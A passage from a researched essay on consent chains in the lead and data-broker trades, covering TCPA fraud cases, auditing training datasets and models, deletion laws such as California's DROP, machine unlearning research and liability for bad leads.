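Some frauds can be detected only by looking at many records together. Royal Seas, a Florida cruise company, hired a firm called Prospects DM to call people who had supposedly ticked a box on a website and transfer those who were interested. The Ninth Circuit's *McCurley v. Royal Seas Cruises, Inc* (2022) describes what Royal Seas knew. It received 2.1 million transferred calls in eighteen months. In 2017, 80,081 of them supposedly originated from one site, diabeteshealth.info, a number that the plaintiffs' expert called implausible at best. Of the 560 people who bought a cruise, 13% had phone numbers that did not match the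 consent data, and 31% had no record matching both their number and surname. One plaintiff, John McCurley, was in the database as "Jose Fernandez".

The appeals court held that a jury could find that these facts should have led Royal Seas to investigate. The facts came from the company's own sales records, so it could have found them with a spreadsheet. People who bought a cruise were presumably among the most likely to have asked about one, which suggests that the other records were worse. TCPAWorld's *20MM Marketing Calls to Sell 560 Cruise Tickets* (2022) calculates an average of 35,710 calls per sale, and a ratio that high is reason enough to investigate.

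Royal Seas would have struggled to check the websites at first. According to an earlier ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California, *McCurley v. Royal Seas Cruises, Inc* (2019), Prospects did not tell Royal Seas which site a lead came from until January 2017. Fluent, the consent-farm company, supplied more than half of Prospects' leads and forbade it to give buyers the site's address, so buyers who accepted that term gave up the means to audit the site.

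### When the record reaches a judge

In *Mantha v. QuoteWizard.com, LLC* (2022), the US District Court for the District of Massachusetts examined a lead that had passed through four companies. Fenix Media, based in Bosnia, said that Joseph Mantha had filled in a form on its Snappy Auto site. It sold the lead to Plural, which sold it to RevPoint, which sold it to QuoteWizard, and each seller guaranteed that the lead complied with the TCPA. The record contained two IP addresses, one belonging to a household in New Jersey and the other to a household in Massachusetts. People in both households denied under oath any link to Mantha or the site. The record also contained a Jornaya LeadiD number, which a Jornaya representative testified had no connection with Mantha or Snappy Auto.

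QuoteWizard blamed Plural for attaching the wrong LeadiD, and argued that "someone, somewhere" had entered Mantha's real details. The judge said this did not show that Mantha had consented, and ruled for him on the issue without a trial. TCPAWorld's *NO DEFENSE* (2022) complains that the result leaves lead buyers without a defence when the fraud happens at the top of the chain, even if they did nothing wrong. That complaint is weaker here because a query to Jornaya would have exposed the mismatched number. RevPoint, which sold QuoteWizard the lead, had no independent way to check its data.

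A court may refuse to consider even a genuine consent record if no witness can authenticate it. In *Hoy v. Medicare Health Advisors*, decided in Iowa in August 2026, the judge refused to consider the company's lead record and Jornaya report because they were out-of-court statements by three companies, "layered one atop another", and no witness with personal knowledge had authenticated them. According to TCPAWorld's *ANOTHER MISS* (2026), the court would probably have considered them with the right affidavits. A buyer should therefore require by contract that the website, the seller and the certificate service each supply a witness statement on request. The company also had recordings, but they began only after a call centre had transferred the calls, so they could not show whether a robot had spoken first.

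Even a well-kept record may not settle whether someone consented if that person denies it under oath. *Van Elzen v. American Home Shield Corporation* (2026), in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin, concerned a form on the company's own site, with no lead seller involved. The name on the form matched the phone's voicemail greeting. A forensic analyst found that David Van Elzen's laptop had visited two similar quote sites that month, and that somebody had deleted browsing records shortly before he sued. He had brought twelve earlier TCPA cases. But the email address on the form misspelled his name, he rented his home and had no use for a home warranty, and the analyst found no visit to the company's site. The judge called the company's evidence strong but left the question of consent to a jury, because only something like irrefutable video would justify disregarding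 Van Elzen's denial. The company still won because of its procedures for avoiding unwanted calls.

The same ruling describes a 2022 case, *Johansen v. Efinancial*, in which the company won on consent itself. The form had the wrong birthday and email address, and the internet address was in another state. But the plaintiff had spent 26 minutes on the phone, expressed interest in $50,000 of life insurance and answered questions about his health before he objected. His statements on the call outweighed the defects in the form, so a buyer should keep every call recording for as long as it keeps certificates. In a case reported in TCPAWorld's *TOTAL MISFIRE* (2026), CarShield produced three recordings against a complaint that alleged at least seven calls, so it could not disprove the man's claim that he had asked it to stop.

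Some denials of consent are false. National Law Review's *Fraudulent TCPA Suit?* (2025) reports that Daniel Human, a frequent plaintiff, disposed of his computer hours before a forensic examination, and that the judge let a fraud claim against him go ahead. *“Calling” Out Fraud* (Maatman, Riley and Garippo, 2026) describes a Florida judge who likewise refused to dismiss a company's fraud claim against a woman who had sued it. Other plaintiffs are unsure whether they consented. Faegre Drinker's *TCPA Case Tossed Because Defendant’s Unequivocal Records Trumped Plaintiff’s Equivocal Recollection* (2026) describes a Texas debt-collection case in which the company's clear records prevailed over the plaintiff's uncertain memory. A denial is a reason to pull the whole file, and an auditor learns much more from five denials involving one supplier than from five spread over twenty suppliers.

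### A true copy of a false record

Some vendors offer digitally signed consent records. The signer's software calculates a seal from the file's contents and a secret key, and anyone can check the seal with the matching public key. If the aggregator changed the purpose on Maria's record from "car insurance" to "financial products", the check would fail. A trusted timestamp also proves that the record existed by a certain date, making it hard to invent consent after a complaint.

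The seal is just as valid on a record that was false from the start. Brian's form would pass, and so would one filled in by a bot. A signature also cannot show that Maria read the wording or understood that "marketing partners" included a debt firm. TCPAWorld's *CRUMBLING* (2024) lists four things a lead buyer has to establish: that the form was valid, that it named the buyer, that the site visit was real, and that the consumer filled in the form. Its author, who defends callers for a living, thinks certificates might establish all but the last.

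Cookie banners provide the best measurement of consent records that were false when made. In 2020, Célestin Matte, Nataliia Bielova and Cristiana Santos published a study of 1,426 European websites whose banners used the advertising industry's consent framework. They used software to read the consent string that each site stored and compared it with what the visitor had done. On 141 sites, about one in ten, the string recorded a "yes" before the visitor had chosen anything. On 27 sites it recorded a "yes" after the visitor had refused. The framework has changed since, so the rates may be different now, but the method still works. A company that buys European app or web data can repeat it by refusing everything on a supplier's site and decoding the stored string.

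An advertiser who received one of those 141 strings could not have told from it that the visitor had not yet touched the banner.

### Auditing a training set

An image dataset has no certificates to check, so an auditor has to look for whatever marks the owners left. In *How Do Data Owners Say No?* (2025), Lee, Hong and colleagues did this for CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image addresses and captions taken from Common Crawl and released for training. They searched 4.8 million images with English captions for copyright notices, then repeated the search on a sample ten times larger and got almost the same percentages.

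| Where the notice was | Images | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the caption | 10,585 | 0.22% |
| In text visible in the picture | 4,307 | 0.09% |
| In the copyright field of the file's metadata | 108,951 | 2.27% |
| In at least one of these | 123,096 | 2.56% |

The separate counts add up to only 747 more than the combined count, so hardly any image had a notice in two places. A developer who searched only the captions would have found fewer than one in ten of the marked images. Scaled up to the full collection, the result implies about 122 million marked images.

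Watermarks were about four times as common as notices of any kind, so most watermarked images must have had no notice. The researchers checked 955 random images by eye and found watermarks on 106, which puts the true share between 9% and 13%. One detector was 97% accurate on a standard test set, but on these web images it found about half of the watermarks, and more than half of the images it flagged had none. The watermark scores published with LAION-5B also caught about half, and two in three of the images they flagged had no watermark.

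Lee and colleagues also read the terms of the 50 web domains that supplied the most images, which together accounted for about 45% of the sample. About 60% of those images came from domains whose terms prohibit scraping. This figure is less reliable than it looks, because many of the domains were storage services such as amazonaws.com, whose terms are not those of the site that displayed the picture. CommonPool gives the address of the image file but not of the page it appeared on, so nobody can look up the right terms.

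The clearest refusals were in robots.txt files. Among images from sites whose files mentioned GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, 93% came from sites that barred it entirely. But this doesn't stop people from downloading CommonPool images, because the tool they use does not identify itself as GPTBot. Many files also barred Common Crawl's bot. The researchers suspect that these sites added the rule after Common Crawl had archived them, in which case the dataset still links to sites that have since refused.

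These numbers are a better measure of ownership claims than of refusals. A photographer whose camera writes her name into every file may not object to AI training, and the absence of a mark doesn't mean that a photographer has agreed to it. Any single check will miss most of the marks, and developers should record the page address as well as the file address for everything they collect.

The study took its categories for terms and robots.txt from the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer research group that had audited text datasets. In 2023 the group traced the licences of more than 1,800 datasets back to their sources. Popular hosting sites had omitted the licence for over 70% of them, and over half of the licences they did list were wrong. Its 2024 audit examined some 14,000 websites behind three large training collections. Within a year, robots.txt restrictions came to cover more than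 5% of the text in one collection, C4, and more than 28% of its most important and actively maintained sources. It also found that a site's terms often contradicted its robots.txt. The figures from both audits are now out of date, but the finding about hosting sites is still a good reason not to copy a licence from a dataset's download page.

### Proving what a model was trained on

Developers often do not release the dataset, so the auditor has only the model. A membership test tries to determine whether the model was trained on a given text. Models usually predict text they were trained on slightly better than comparable new text, so the tester measures how well the model predicts Maria's post and compares the score with scores for posts that cannot have been in the training data.

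Tests for whether a model was trained on a particular piece of ordinary text hardly work. Michael Duan and colleagues tried them in 2024 on open models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters and public training data, and in most settings the tests barely beat guessing. In 2025 Jamie Hayes and colleagues tried a version that takes far more computing, because it requires training many comparison models with and without the text. On models of up to a billion parameters, its score in realistic conditions stayed below 0.7, on a scale where 0.5 is a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Akgül, Borg and colleagues conclude in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) that, given this research, such tests can neither reliably confirm nor refute the use of a specific record. A model reciting a long passage word for word is much better evidence, as the Munich court found with song lyrics, but a model is unlikely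 to recite one post about fainting.

Owners have a better chance of detecting that a model trained on their text if they plant sentences in it before a crawler arrives. Matthieu Meeus and colleagues hid invented sentences in books and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on them. Long sequences repeated 1,000 times gave a detection score of 0.75, while medium-length ones repeated 100 times went undetected. Unlike an ordinary membership test, planted text lets the owner calculate the risk of a false alarm. She writes 1,000 similar random sentences, publishes one and keeps the rest secret. If the model assigns the published sentence the highest probability of the thousand, the chance of that happening by luck is one in a thousand. The method costs the owner almost nothing, but a developer who filters out repeated text will remove the planted sentences, and a thousand repetitions are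 easier for a publisher than for someone with one blog.

The strongest method needs the developer's cooperation. Verifiable Fine-Tuning lets a developer prove which data it used without showing the data to anyone:

1. Before training, the developer calculates a fingerprint for each example together with its source and licence, combines the fingerprints into a single number and publishes it. Changing any example afterwards would change the number.
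2. For each training step, software produces a cryptographic proof that the examples came from that list and that the model changed according to the declared recipe.
3. The software folds all of these proofs into one, which anybody can check against the published number.

The final proof is 4 to 6 megabytes and takes less than a fifth of a second to check. Producing it takes 17 to 31 seconds for each training step. One of the test datasets has 200,000 examples, which in batches of 64 means 3,125 steps, or 15 to 27 hours if the steps run one after another. The fine-tuned model predicted text 2–3% worse than one trained without proofs. By design, a false proof has a negligible chance of passing, a far lower error rate than that of any membership test.

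But the system covers only fine-tuning, in which a developer adapts an existing model, and only the kind that trains small added components and leaves the original model unchanged. The proof shows nothing about the data used to train the original model, which is where Maria's posts would most likely be.

The licence labels are another weakness, because the developer supplies them. If it labels her 2015 post "licensed", the proof will confirm that it trained on a post with that label, whether or not she licensed it. Still, the published number stops the developer from swapping the list unnoticed after a complaint. An auditor with access to the list could sample 300 entries, as insurer A did with its leads, and look for the people who wrote them.

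## Withdrawal, deletion and liability when a consent chain fails

An audit may show that Maria never agreed to hear from the debt firm, or she may have agreed and since changed her mind. Either way, she wants the calls to stop and her details deleted, and she may also want compensation. No single company in the chain has to do all of this.

### Why a withdrawal stops at one company

Companies passed Maria's permission down the chain because each earned money by doing so, but none earns anything by sending a withdrawal back up. The aggregator would spoil a lead it can still sell, and the debt firm usually does not know who else bought the same record. Consent certificates do not record withdrawals, so next month's buyer will see that she consented but not that she withdrew.

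Under American law, the caller is responsible for stopping calls when a consumer opts out. The FCC revised this duty in an order of 1 October 2026, which took effect on 25 November. *FCC Revises TCPA Rules for Informational Calls, Seeks Comment on Further Changes*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, summarizes the main changes. If a consumer opts out in reply to a marketing robocall, the caller must stop all marketing robocalls to them. If they opt out of an informational message, such as an appointment reminder, the caller may apply the request only to messages of that type.

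Callers may also now choose how people withdraw consent. Since 2015 they had been required to honour any reasonable method, including a remark to a live agent. Under the new rule a caller can name one or more methods, provided it states them clearly on the call or in the text, and ignore requests made any other way. The permitted methods are a voice or keypress option during the call, a reply containing one of seven words such as "stop" or "cancel", and a website or phone number. The caller has ten business days to act on a request made by a method it has named.

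The National Consumer Law Center's *Reply Comments* (2026) supported an exclusive opt-out method if it was easy, automated and clearly disclosed, according to the FCC's *Rules and Regulations Implementing the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991* (2026), the draft that the agency published before the vote. Businesses had complained that some litigants avoided the plain opt-out and used odd phrases that software would miss so that they could sue. An automatic "stop" probably works better than a request that a clerk has to read. But Maria must now read each caller's instructions, because a method that one company has to honor may not work with another.

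The draft also says that one request revokes consent to "all future telemarketing robocalls from any caller". This must mean one request for each company, not one for the whole partner list, because the rule's own text has "from that caller". Suppose Maria's click reached 8,663 partners and only one in twenty ever robocalls her. She would need 433 opt-outs, and each company could keep calling for up to ten business days after hers. The order doesn't require any of them to tell the aggregator, which can sell her number to another company. One would expect such a rule to produce the result of the Vekaria experiment, in which opting out made little detectable difference.

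A do-not-call request to a telemarketer now applies to its affiliates only if the consumer would reasonably expect that, given the caller's name and the product. The American Bankers Association, the National Consumer Law Center and the debt collectors' association ACA International have jointly proposed treating an affiliate or division as a separate caller if it obtained its own consent and always presented itself under its own name. The FCC asked for comments by 25 November and replies by 28 December. The separate-consent condition matters most for lead buyers. If a partner list names six companies from one group, those companies will argue that one click gave each of them its own consent, and Maria would then have to opt out six times.

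European law goes further. In *Proximus* (2022), a man asked a telephone directory company to remove his number, but it reappeared when his phone operator sent the company an update. The EU's highest court held that where several companies rely on a single consent, the person can withdraw it by telling any one of them. That company must then inform the company that supplied the data and those it passed the data to. So if Maria lived in Lyon, one message would be legally enough, though in practice its effect would still depend on each company knowing the next one in the chain and notifying it.

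A person who withdraws consent also needs someone to receive the withdrawal, and the company that collected the data may have sold it. Connecticut's attorney general, William Tong, objected to an auction planned for 1 December 2026 of private conversations from 21 million users of the chatbot service Character.AI. Greenwich Free Press' *CT Attorney General Tong Challenges Plan to Auction off Character.AI Users’ Private* reports that the terms did not require the buyer to protect the conversations.

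### One request to every registered broker

California instead requires data brokers to retrieve withdrawal requests themselves. The Delete Act, passed in 2023, told the state's privacy agency, now known as CalPrivacy, to build a website where one request reaches every registered broker. That website, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), opened to the public on 1 January 2026, and brokers have had to act on its requests since 1 August.

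CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) explains the steps. A separate state system first confirms that the person lives in California, and DROP keeps only the result. The person then enters a name, phone number and email address, and can add a phone's advertising identifier or a car's identification number. DROP immediately hashes each entry, turning it into a scrambled code much as TrustedForm does. Brokers hash their own records the same way. If two codes match, the broker must delete the record within 45 days, according to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026).

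CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (DROP)* sets out the continuing duty, which is to check the platform at least every 45 days. The law firm Benesch adds that brokers must keep a suppression list. This deals with an old trick. Sherman (2025), in *Don’t Believe Data Brokers Saying Data Deletion Is Snake Oil*, accuses brokers of refilling their databases with people who had asked to be removed. (Sherman has advised companies that sell deletion services.)

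By early October more than 550,000 Californians had signed up, and there were over 650 registered brokers. CalPrivacy reports that 99% of users had data deleted by at least one broker and 70% by a hundred or more. The brokers reported these figures themselves, and the figures cover about two months of processing, though the agency calls it three. The results are still far better than what came before. Californians already had the right to request deletion, but people do not write to companies they have never heard of. Bloomberg Government's *Most California Data Brokers Saw Few Privacy Opt-Out Requests* found that close to 150 of some 570 brokers had received no deletion requests in their latest reporting period.

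Matching is the weak point. If a broker knows Maria by an old email address, its code won't match hers, and the record stays. Sherman describes an industry lawyer's argument that a broker with only device identifiers cannot find a person from a name and postal address. The optional advertising identifier field partly solves this, if Maria knows how to find her identifier and has not changed phones.

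The platform also reaches only the middle of a chain, because the statute that CalPrivacy's *Delete Request and Opt-Out Platform (“DROP”) Update and Presentation* (2025) quotes does not count a company with a "direct relationship" to the person as a broker. If Maria lived in Sacramento, her one request would work like this:

| Who holds her details | Effect of a DROP request |
|---|---|
| Comparison website | None on what she typed in, because she dealt with it directly |
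| Aggregator | Must delete her record and stop selling it |
| Location broker | The same, if she supplied the right identifier |
| Debt firm | None, if it buys leads and never sells them |

She would still have to ask the website to delete her form and the debt firm to stop calling. But her record would become much harder to resell, because a registered broker that bought it again would have to remove it at its next check.

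Most enforcement so far has been against companies that failed to register. PPC Land's *California's DROP platform hits 242,000 sign-ups in its first 8 weeks* mentions a December 2025 case against Rickenbacher Data, a Texas firm. Rutan & Tucker's *California Data Broker Developments* lists three more from August and September 2026: LocateSmarter must pay $116,490, Cybba $52,400 and SalesIntel Research $36,400, which is less than four years of the new $9,500 registration fee. Law360's *Calif. Agency Reveals 1st Privacy Action Against Data Broker* describes an allegation that an Iowa broker demanded unnecessary information from people who wanted to opt out.

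The penalty for ignoring deletion requests is $200 per request per day, so a broker that held data on all 550,000 users and deleted none of it would in theory owe $110 million for each day. White's *CalPrivacy discusses DROP enforcement, data broker fee hike* reports that only 30% of brokers had begun processing requests in the first week. The industry has asked for limited enforcement in the first year. Lawmakers have instead passed a measure that shortens the cycle to 30 days, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California’s Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*.

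### Connecticut and the people-search companies

Connecticut passed the second such law in May 2026. Under the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Consumer Privacy and Protection* (2026), brokers must register by January 2027, the state must open its deletion system by July 2028, and brokers must start using it that October. Independent audits begin in 2031. A broker that has deleted somebody's data may not keep or use anything it later acquires about that person, with fifteen exceptions. One exception permits "internal research to develop, improve or repair any product, service or technology". A broker training its own AI model on records that people had asked it to delete would surely cite that clause.

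Connecticut's definition of a data broker has no "direct relationship" test, so it might cover a quote website, but the website's operator may be exempt. Fox Rothschild's *Connecticut's New Data Broker Law SB 4* (2026) points to an exemption for businesses whose data concerns people in a contractual or similar relationship with them, and calls the law's exemptions more forgiving than California's. An operator whose button also accepts the site's terms of use will say that it has a contract with everyone who pressed it.

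The same act bans the sale of precise location data, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Third Time's the Charm* notes. This is the most direct response to consent laundering in any of these laws, because nobody has to trace consent for a sale that is illegal.

The Connecticut Attorney General's *Rights and Requirements Related to New and Updated Privacy Laws* (2026) describes expanded rights to delete profiles generated from publicly available information. Spokeo and other people-search companies, which assemble and publish such profiles, have challenged this part of the law in federal court. Law360's *Spokeo Says Conn. Privacy Law Targets Protected Speech* reports their complaint that the law singles out publishers of public material and imposes "draconian penalties" for speech.

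They have a serious free-speech argument. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the US Supreme Court treated creating and sharing information as speech when it struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale of doctors' prescribing records for marketing. A company needs nobody's consent to copy a property register. The state can answer that a profile combining an address, relatives and past phone numbers makes a person easier to find than any single register did. Law360's *Data Brokers Can't Pause Judicial Privacy Law Fight* reports that the Third Circuit is considering a similar question, whether a state law shielding judges' personal details is constitutional. The free-speech argument is much weaker for the sellers of Maria's lead, because her phone number came from a private form. No court has yet ruled on Connecticut's law.

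### Deleting the model

Deleting a record does not change a model already trained on it. The FTC has therefore made companies destroy the model too, a remedy lawyers call algorithmic disgorgement. It is meant to stop companies from keeping the profit from data they had no right to use.

The FTC developed this remedy in three orders against companies that had dealt directly with the people whose data they used. It alleged that Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever, applied face recognition to most users' pictures without asking them. The 2021 order required Everalbum to delete the face data and any recognition models built with users' photos. In 2022 WW, formerly Weight Watchers, paid $1.5 million and had to destroy algorithms derived from data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid, whose face-recognition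 cameras had wrongly flagged shoppers as thieves, accepted a five-year ban on using the technology in 2023. It also had to delete its images and everything developed from them, and to direct third parties to do the same, which is the only one of these terms that covers data passed to others.

By the time of the order against it, Everalbum had become Paravision, a face-recognition supplier, and it told reporters that its latest system no longer used Ever photos. So it lost only an old model. Deletion hurts a company most when it has no newer model, and investigations take years, which can give the company time to build one.

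Since 2025 the FTC has required deletion unevenly. Its order against the location brokers Gravy Analytics and Venntel, final in January 2025, covers past location data and the products made from it. Its OkCupid settlement of March 2026 required no deletion, though Clarifai later certified its own deletion. Private settlements can also leave models in place. Anthropic's settlement with authors requires it to destroy its pirated book files, but not the models it trained.

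Companies can fairly object to destroying a model when one bad source supplied only a tiny share of its training data. If 3,000 photographs out of 300 million lacked permission, destroying the model punishes the developer far beyond the wrong and takes a useful tool from everyone else. A court could instead order the developer to retrain the model without those photographs by a fixed date, or to remove their influence from the existing model. Removal is the hardest to carry out, though it seems ideal.

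### Taking one person out of a trained model

A language model contains no entry for Maria. Training starts with random numbers and adjusts them a little after each batch of text:

new values = old values − (step size × gradient of the error on this batch)

Training on the batch that contained her 2015 post changed the model's weights slightly. Every later update started from those changed weights, so subtracting that one update would not remove the post's effect on the later ones. Retraining the model without the post would remove its effect exactly.

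*Machine Unlearning* (2021), by Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues, describes a way to delete data from a trained model with less retraining. The method splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. With twenty shards, a deletion means retraining only one model, which takes roughly a twentieth of the compute. But each model is weaker because it sees only a twentieth of the data, so the method is a poor fit for large language models.

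Most research therefore tries to edit the finished model. The aim is to make it indistinguishable from a model that was never trained on the data, and by that standard the results are poor. For the 2024 benchmark MUSE, Weijia Shi and colleagues tested eight methods of removing news articles or the Harry Potter books from models with seven billion parameters. Most methods reduced word-for-word recitation, but seven of the eight left clear statistical traces of the deleted text, and many damaged the model's other abilities. Performance also declined as deletion requests accumulated, which would be the biggest concern for a company with half a million of them.

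Two other studies from 2024 suggest that unlearning often hides knowledge without removing it. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues compressed models that had been through unlearning to four bits per number, a routine way to run models on cheaper hardware. On average, the models showed 21% of the supposedly forgotten knowledge before compression and 83% after it. Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger briefly retrained models on some of the forgotten facts, and the models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on other forgotten facts left out of the retraining.

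These experiments used small models and methods that researchers have since worked to improve, so the percentages may not hold for current systems. A reviewer still has good reason to ask any supplier who promises unlearning whether it tested the model after compression and further training.

Maria may not need her data fully removed from the model. If she fears that the model will repeat her medical history, a filter that blocks such answers may be enough, as long as nobody else can download the model and remove the filter. If she objects to the company profiting from her post, the company can realistically promise to drop the post from its dataset before the next training run. That promise helps because developers replace their models often, but she would first have to be able to find the post in the dataset.

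### Who pays for a bad lead

Congress set the damages for unlawful robocalls in 1991. A person can claim her actual loss or $500 per call, whichever is greater, and a judge may raise this to as much as $1,500 if the caller acted wilfully or knowingly. An honest mistake about consent is no defence to the $500. The caller also has to prove consent, which is sensible because the person called cannot prove that she never visited a website.

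If the debt firm makes the call itself, it is liable whatever the lead seller told it. If it hires a call centre, Maria has to show that the centre acted for the firm. The FCC accepted in 2013 that ordinary agency principles apply, under which a company is responsible for callers it authorised, for callers it led others to believe it had authorised, and for calls whose benefits it knowingly accepted afterwards. In *Krakauer v. Dish Network* (2019), Dish, a satellite-television company, blamed an independent retailer for calls to numbers on the Do Not Call Registry. The jury awarded $400 for each of 51,119 calls, the judge tripled the award because Dish had ignored warnings, and the Fourth Circuit upheld the total of about $61 million.

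The QuoteWizard case shows that the buyer can bear the loss in a lead chain. The suppliers' guarantees did not defeat Joseph Mantha's claim, and in 2025 QuoteWizard agreed to pay $19 million to settle with the class. QuoteWizard had to seek any recovery from those suppliers itself.

A buyer's usual protection is an indemnity, a clause in which the supplier promises to reimburse the buyer. A seller of 10,000 aged leads at 40 cents takes in $4,000. If none of those people consented and the buyer plays each of them one recorded message, the buyer owes $5 million, or $15 million at the higher rate. A seller of that size cannot repay that, whatever it signed, and Response Tree could not pay its judgment either. Insurance may not fill the gap, because many business policies exclude TCPA claims. A buyer can make an indemnity more reliable by asking to see a policy that covers these claims, or by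 holding back part of the price until the four-year limit for suing has passed.

The GDPR uses a different rule with a similar result. Each company involved in the same unlawful processing can be liable to the person for the full damage, and a company that pays it must recover the others' shares itself. A company avoids liability only by proving that it was in no way responsible.

### Strict liability or better forms

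The argument for making the final user of the data pay regardless of fault is that it has the money, chooses its suppliers and can inspect the consent records. Insurer A can sample 300 leads in a week, while Maria cannot investigate even one aggregator. Better consent forms help only if people read them, and few do.

The development of the phone-lead and location-data trades offers some evidence for this. The obvious reason many buyers of phone leads insist on consent certificates is fear of owing $500 a call. Location brokers faced no such claims and relied on their suppliers' promises. The comparison is imperfect, because people notice unwanted calls but not the sale of their location records.

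That difference limits the argument. Suppose 2% of leads lack consent, the buyer makes one robocall to each lead, and one wronged person in a thousand sues. The expected damages per lead are 0.02 × 0.001 × $500, or one cent, and no sensible buyer would spend more than that on checking. If class actions raise that rate to one in ten, the figure is a dollar, more than twice the price of an aged lead, and the buyer will either check or stop buying. So a high penalty changes behaviour only if wronged people find out and can sue together. It also affects only the conduct it covers, and the debt firm can avoid most of the robocall rules by having a person dial.

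The main objection to strict liability is that it would raise costs and favour companies that already own their data. This is partly right for phone leads, since a small insurance agency would pay more for each lead, though it can already afford exclusive ones. The objection is much stronger for AI. A start-up has to buy or scrape the kind of data Meta collects from its own users, so a rule aimed at bought data would favour Meta. The Delete Act already favours companies like Meta because it does not cover data people gave a company directly. The liability would also be much larger in AI. At $500 a person, a developer that trained on posts by 100 million people would owe $50 billion, which would end such training rather than make developers more careful.

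Lawmakers could meet the first of these objections by attaching liability to the unexpected use, whoever collected the data. A platform that trained on its users' old posts would then face the same claim as a start-up that had bought them. Lawmakers could meet the second by setting a much lower sum for training data, or by leaving the matter to a regulator that can order a model to be retrained.

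Small buyers also need a safe harbour, and the FCC already provides a narrow one. A caller who reaches a reassigned number has a defence if it checked the Reassigned Numbers Database and the database wrongly showed that the number had not changed hands. The defence requires a specific check that a court can verify, so a supplier's warranty is not enough. A similar rule for leads could reduce the $500 in statutory damages to actual loss for a buyer that had claimed the consent certificate, confirmed that the consent wording named it and passed every opt-out back to the seller.
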